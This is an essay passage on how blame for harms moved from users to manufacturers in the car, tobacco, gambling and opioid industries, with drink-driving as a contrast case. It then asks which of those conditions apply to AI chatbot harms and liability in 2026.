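Around 1910, most Americans thought city streets were for everyone and that a motorist who drove faster than a horse was responsible for the results. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes how the car industry changed their minds. Traffic accidents probably killed more than 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, and about three quarters of the dead in cities were pedestrians. Half of those pedestrians were children under 16, according to *The Modern Moloch*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode about Norton's research.

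In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a device that would shut off every car's engine at 25 miles per hour. Local car interests paid for a large "vote no" campaign and won by seven to one. The threat convinced the industry it had to change what people thought a street was for. Chicago Motor Club president Charles Hayes had already warned of "almost unbearable restrictions" unless pedestrians took more responsibility for their own safety.

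The auto industry's best tool for blaming pedestrians was the word "jaywalker". A "jay" was a country bumpkin. Boy Scouts handed cards to people who crossed in the wrong place, and at a New York parade a Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker. Factories had already used similar ridicule. After new state laws made employers responsible for workplace accidents, safety posters showed "Otto Nobetter", a fool who maimed himself every week. The posters put some of the responsibility back on workers.

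Pedestrians resisted. Women in Kansas City hit policemen with their parasols, and critics tried the term "jay driver", which never caught on. But by 1930 most people accepted that streets were mainly for cars. Norton's sources show clearly who promoted the word "jaywalker" and why, but not how much it contributed to the change. The danger of cars also kept people off the streets, and parents who had never heard the word still called their children indoors.

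The phrase "the nut behind the wheel" blamed drivers for crashes. As Weingroff recounts in *A Moment in Time* (2021), a history published by the federal highway agency, the car industry supported better roads and more skilful drivers while making cars bigger and faster. Ford advertised a safer design in 1956, but when it sold badly, the industry stopped mentioning safety in its advertising.

The lawyer Ralph Nader attacked this arrangement in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). He argued that car and insurance companies paid for driver-safety campaigns because these cost less than making cars safer. He didn't claim that drivers were blameless, but he told a Senate committee in February 1966 that even people who were drunk or looking out of the window deserved a "second line of defense", a car that protected them in a crash. A car's design was also much easier to change than the behaviour of every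 driver.

Then the press discovered that General Motors (GM) had hired private detectives to find damaging information about Nader, and the company's president had to apologise at a televised hearing. By September Congress had passed laws on vehicle and highway safety with almost no opposition. *Automobile Safety*, an encyclopedia article, also credits trial lawyers, the Johnson administration and customers who were fed up with defective cars, so Nader and GM's blunder only partly explain why the laws passed.

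Judges disagreed about whether a carmaker had to plan for crashes. In 1966 a federal appeals court held in *Evans v. General Motors* that a car's "intended purpose" did not include collisions, even if the maker could foresee them. GM used the same defence in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation*, after a head-on crash drove the steering mechanism of Erling Larsen's Chevrolet Corvair into his head. The Eighth Circuit rejected it in 1968, calling GM's idea of intended use "much too narrow and unrealistic". The judges considered collisions "statistically inevitable" and cited an estimate that between a quarter and two thirds of all cars would at some time be in an accident that injured or killed someone. They held that GM had to take reasonable care to limit injuries when its cars crashed, though it did not have to build an accident-proof car. The court that decided *Evans* overruled it in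 1977.

In *Larsen*, the court separated the cause of the crash from the cause of the injury. Even if a driver was entirely to blame for hitting another car, GM could still be liable for the injury the steering column then caused. The same distinction would help in the methotrexate case, where the patient's decision to ask about a dose is a separate event from the harm done by a wrong answer.

Better car design saved lives, but it also depended on drivers' cooperation. NHTSA, the regulator that grew out of the 1966 laws, estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 American lives since 1960. Seat belts accounted for more than half, but in the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore one. Car makers' equipment delivered its full benefit only after states passed laws aimed at drivers and passengers. NHTSA also concluded in 1972 that the early Corvair, the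 most famous example in Nader's book, handled about as safely as comparable cars.

### Free choice and nicotine

Cigarette companies said that smokers chose to smoke. Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation*, found that the industry seldom said "personal responsibility" and preferred "freedom of choice". The industry used that phrase to appeal to liberty in advertising and lobbying, and to argue in court that smokers alone were to blame for their illnesses. According to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, the industry boasted for over 40 years that it had never lost a case.

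The tobacco industry's argument that smoking was a free choice depended on smokers being able to stop. According to a memo from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, companies "can't defend smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted'" (quoted in Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018, *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*). The industry had believed since the 1960s that nicotine was addictive, but in 1994 the heads of seven companies told Congress under oath that they believed it was not.

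Two things broke this defence. A lawsuit in Minnesota made millions of pages of company documents public, so anyone could compare what executives said with what they knew. State governments also sued for the cost of treating sick smokers. "Free choice" was a poor answer to that claim, because the states had paid for the treatment without choosing the risk. In 1998 four companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. Meta's settlement with the American states over social media follows a similar pattern, since the plaintiffs can't be blamed for overusing the product.

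Philip Morris then became the first large tobacco company to admit that smoking was addictive. Elias and colleagues found that its executives expected the admission to protect them, because a smoker who had been told of the danger would have a weaker claim. The company had resisted such a warning for decades. Privately, its scientists thought nicotine was only one cause of smoking, along with psychology and social surroundings. The researchers infer that the industry's advertising and lobbying help to keep people addicted. That seems likely, although they worked from 153 documents selected from an incomplete archive.

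Tobacco companies continued to appeal to consumer choice. *Tobacco industry messaging around harm*, a study of documents from 2011 to 2021, found that Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco used this appeal to promote their newer products.

### "Responsible gambling"

Gambling companies rarely deny that some of their customers are addicted, but they promote "responsible gambling", which usually means information, self-imposed limits and help for people in trouble. The best-known version of this idea is the Reno Model, which the psychologists Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer published in 2004. They argued that companies and governments should inform gamblers, but that the final decision to gamble belongs to the individual.

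Charles Livingstone and Angela Rintoul argued in *Moving on from responsible gambling* (2020) that the responsible gambling approach concentrates on a few "problem gamblers" and leaves a harmful product alone. Much of the evidence about the product came from *Addiction by Design* (2012), in which the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll described how the makers of slot machines in Las Vegas adjusted speed, seating and near misses to keep people playing longer.

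A campaign that persuaded everyone to gamble responsibly would cost the industry a large part of its income, which is a further reason to be suspicious of such campaigns. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, estimated in 2010 that problem gamblers supplied about 40 percent of spending on gaming machines, with a range of 22 to 60 percent. In Britain, an industry-funded body told people "When the fun stops, stop". Philip Newall and colleagues tested the slogan in an online experiment published in 2022 and found no sign that it reduced betting.

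Blame for gambling harm has moved only partway from gamblers to the industry. Australia's government dropped a plan for compulsory betting limits on gambling machines in 2012 after the clubs that own many of them campaigned against it. Britain cut the maximum stake on its fastest betting-shop machines from £100 to £2 in 2019, and in 2025 it limited stakes on online slots. Regulators could set these limits without deciding whether any particular gambler was weak or machine defective.

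### Purdue's "abusers"

Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, in 1996, and told doctors that the drug's slow release made abuse less likely. People soon learned to crush the tablets to get the whole dose at once. In 2001 Richard Sackler, then Purdue's president, wrote in an email that the company had to "hammer on the abusers in every way possible", and called them "the culprits and the problem". The email became public in 2019, when Massachusetts quoted it in a lawsuit.

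Sackler's word divided customers into innocent patients and guilty abusers, but some patients became addicted to tablets that a doctor had prescribed. Federal records released in 2019 showed that companies had shipped about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills to American pharmacies and other outlets in seven years, and a few reckless individuals could hardly explain demand on that scale. Who counts as blameless also depends partly on prejudice. Sociologists and physicians who studied press coverage noticed that many of the sympathetic victims were white and suburban, whereas reporters had often treated black and Latino drug users as criminals.

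A company affiliated with Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors about OxyContin, and Purdue Pharma itself pleaded guilty to further federal crimes in 2020. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a settlement worth about $7.4 billion, most of it from the Sackler family.

In 2010 Purdue also replaced OxyContin with a tablet that was much harder to crush. The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula found in 2018 that heroin deaths then rose fastest in states where misuse of OxyContin had been most common. The new tablet may well have protected people who had not yet started misusing the drug, but many who were already addicted switched to heroin, which was worse. An AI company that abruptly withdraws a companion chatbot from people who depend on it could face a milder version of this problem.

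### What helped to move the blame

Five conditions recur in these histories, though not in every one.

| | Cars | Tobacco | Gambling machines | Opioids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Minor role | Decisive | Minor role | Important |
| Statistics across many users | Road deaths | Cancer and heart disease | Spending by problem gamblers | Overdoses and pill shipments |
| Feasible safer design | Belts, better steering columns | No safe cigarette | Lower stakes, slower play | Tablets that resist crushing |
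| Victims seen as blameless | Passengers, children | Non-smokers, taxpayers | Gamblers' families | Patients, newborns |
| Institution able to act | Congress, courts | States, courts | Regulators, unevenly | States, prosecutors, courts |

Blame can shift from users to makers without a safer design, as it did with tobacco, or without a large leak of company secrets, as it did with cars. Statistics matter because a single crash can always be blamed on a driver, but tens of thousands of similar deaths each year are hard to explain by carelessness alone. An institution with legal powers may matter most, since lawsuits and investigations produced many of the documents and some of the statistics. But critics won at least something in these famous cases, so a fair test would also need industries where all five conditions were present and users still took the blame.

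### Drink-driving, where the driver stayed responsible

Drink-driving is a useful test case because the roads became safer even though the public never stopped blaming the driver. In the United States, Mothers Against Drunk Driving took ownership of the problem, in Gusfield's sense. Candy Lightner founded the group in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter. A review published by The Communication Initiative describes drink-driving as more or less non-existent as a major social problem before then. That is an exaggeration, since Britain had set a legal alcohol limit in 1967, but the group did change American politics.

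Drunk drivers deserve the blame because they usually know they have been drinking, can often get home another way and put strangers at risk. Yet the measures that moral outrage suggests did not work best. According to Homel, tougher penalties "show no promise at all", and most serious alcohol-related crashes involve drivers with no earlier conviction. Britain's 1967 alcohol limit for drivers reduced crashes at first, but the effect faded within a few years as drivers realised that the police seldom caught anyone.

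Random breath testing in Australia had a lasting effect. Every extra thousand tests a day cut serious accidents by about 6 percent, and lowering the legal limit from 0.08 to 0.05 cut them by another 10 percent in some states. The tests also gave heavy drinkers an excuse to refuse another round. Holding drivers responsible worked because governments backed it with a clear limit, a quick test and a high chance of being stopped. Homel also recommends safer cars and roads, since an airbag protects a drunk driver's passengers too.

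Some AI harms resemble drink-driving. People who use a chatbot to undress a classmate's photograph know what they are doing and can easily stop, and the provider can often trace the request. Clear laws and reliable enforcement against these users make sense, even if developers must also block such requests. Overreliance resembles drink-driving much less. The methotrexate patient had no equivalent of a 0.05 blood-alcohol limit, and no test could have shown the patient that evening how much trust was too much.

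### Whether individual remedies crowd out larger ones

Even a sensible remedy for individuals could do harm if it made people less interested in changing the product. Chater and Loewenstein (2023) make this criticism of their own field, behavioural science, in *The i-frame and the s-frame*. Both had spent years designing "nudges", small changes meant to help people choose better. They use "i-frame" for the search for causes and cures in individuals, and "s-frame" for the same search in rules and institutions.

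Chater and Loewenstein describe a pattern in which a company facing regulation says the problem is a matter of personal responsibility. Researchers offer to help individuals do better, and politicians hope this will spare them an unpopular tax or rule. The help achieves little, while the company keeps lobbying over the rules. For example, BP promoted the personal "carbon footprint", and nearly 300,000 people completed its online calculator in 2004. Chater and Loewenstein don't think the executives have to be unusually greedy for this to happen, since the system rewards them for protecting their companies.

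Nudges have disappointed many of their supporters. In 126 trials run by two American government nudge units, the average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. But a small effect can be worth having if the nudge costs almost nothing. If a better warning changed the behavior of 1.4 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, that would be 12.6 million people.

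The claim that individual remedies reduce support for larger ones rests on a few experiments. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein found in 2019 that just telling people about a possible green-energy nudge reduced their support for a carbon tax. In Seth Werfel's 2017 study of Japanese households, people randomly assigned to report their energy-saving actions were also less supportive of such a tax.

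Other results are less worrying. Chater and Loewenstein themselves cite a review of many studies that found only a small negative effect on support for policy. When Hagmann and his colleagues told participants how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax rose, so honesty about a remedy's limits may prevent the loss of support. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber reported in 2021 that attention to personal behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. Weber had earlier proposed one of the mechanisms used to explain crowding out, in which people worry less about a danger once they have done one thing about it.

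Chater and Loewenstein also argue that the brain can hold only one frame at a time. That may be true of a picture that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, but voters have months to think about a policy and can hear from both sides. Chater and Loewenstein concede that systemic policies can fail or backfire, and that many supporters of nudges also want systemic policies.

Maitra and colleagues apply a similar argument to AI. They point out that people often discuss AI's energy use in terms of single queries, much as BP's calculator counted one household's emissions, and that some commentators have urged users to stop saying "please" to chatbots. They blame Sam Altman for encouraging this by calling politeness a waste of money, but this is unfair because he had written that the money was "well spent". Their argument about companion apps is stronger. They ask why teenagers can use an app at all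 if it is so misleading that it needs a notice saying the character isn't real. They want remedies such as compensation and product recalls.

Nobody seems to have tested whether AI literacy lessons or disclaimers make people less willing to regulate developers, but lawmakers have pursued both literacy and regulation. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required companies to improve their staff's AI literacy and required providers to make high-risk systems safer. The lobbying that Chater and Loewenstein describe is easier to document. In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. But Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 the next month, so AI companies are less united than the tobacco companies were.

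### Which conditions AI meets in 2026

Parents have begun to take ownership of chatbot harms to children as a public issue, much as Lightner did with drink-driving. Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia both spoke about the companies' choices when they testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Of the victims, the public is least likely to blame their children, the women in Grok's pictures, and the couple whom a Tesla hit in Key Largo. Lawyers who file invented citations get much less sympathy, and adults attached to AI companions are somewhere in between.

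Critics can often point to a feasible safer design. xAI restricted Grok within two weeks, and the Raines want OpenAI to restore a refusal rule that ChatGPT once had. False answers are harder to fix, because no developer can yet build a chatbot that never makes a mistake. But a design that flags doubtful answers may still limit the harm they do, just as a better steering column reduces injuries in a crash without preventing it.

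Internal documents from AI companies are only starting to appear. K.G.M.'s lawyers could show jurors Meta's internal memos, whereas much of the public argument about ChatGPT still relies on chat transcripts and OpenAI's published policies. The coordinated suits in California could change this if they get far enough that companies must hand over evidence. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to provide information about their companion chatbots.

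The largest gap is the lack of good injury statistics. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which was about 1.2 million people a week. That figure doesn't measure whether ChatGPT makes them safer. To find out, a regulator would need to compare outcomes between versions of the model, or between similar people who do and don't use it. The government could count deaths per mile driven for cars, but no public body counts deaths or injuries per million conversations.

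The institutions that can act are scattered. Courts can award damages, states can sue, and the EU can fine companies. The United States has no chatbot regulator comparable to NHTSA, which can set design standards for every car and order a recall.

A chatbot also has far more uses than a car. The judges in *Larsen* could say that driving leads to collisions, but people use ChatGPT for homework, medical questions, companionship and occasionally crime. It was handling about 2.5 billion prompts a day by mid-2025, so something that happens once in ten million prompts would happen 250 times a day. At that scale almost any misuse is inevitable, so foreseeability alone can't separate a careless developer from a careful one. Courts will have to use something like Judge Hand's test, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent.

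AI systems also change after release. An investigator in 1968 could buy another 1963 Corvair and crash-test it, but a user's lawyer may find that the company has withdrawn the version that gave the advice, as OpenAI says happened in Sam's overdose case. Developers can fix a fault for every user overnight, which no car maker could do with a steering column, but they can remove a safeguard just as quickly. Regulators could require companies to keep old versions and their instructions for several years so experts can test them after an injury.

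Conversation logs may be the biggest difference from the older cases. No one recorded every cigarette advertisement a smoker saw, or what a driver was thinking before a crash. A chatbot's log can show each warning it gave, each attempt to get around a safeguard and each dangerous answer, so it holds evidence against both the user and the company. In Adam Raine's case, OpenAI's count of referrals and his parents' count of flagged messages came from the same months of chats.

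Chat logs also let a company notice danger in time to help, which GM could not do with a drunk driver, but a duty to read every chat would destroy users' privacy. The logs also give the company an unusual advantage in any lawsuit, because it may already hold the plaintiff's own account of their family, illnesses and crises. GM had to hire detectives to learn about Nader's private life. A court can partly correct this imbalance by making the company disclose its test results and design decisions along with the chats.
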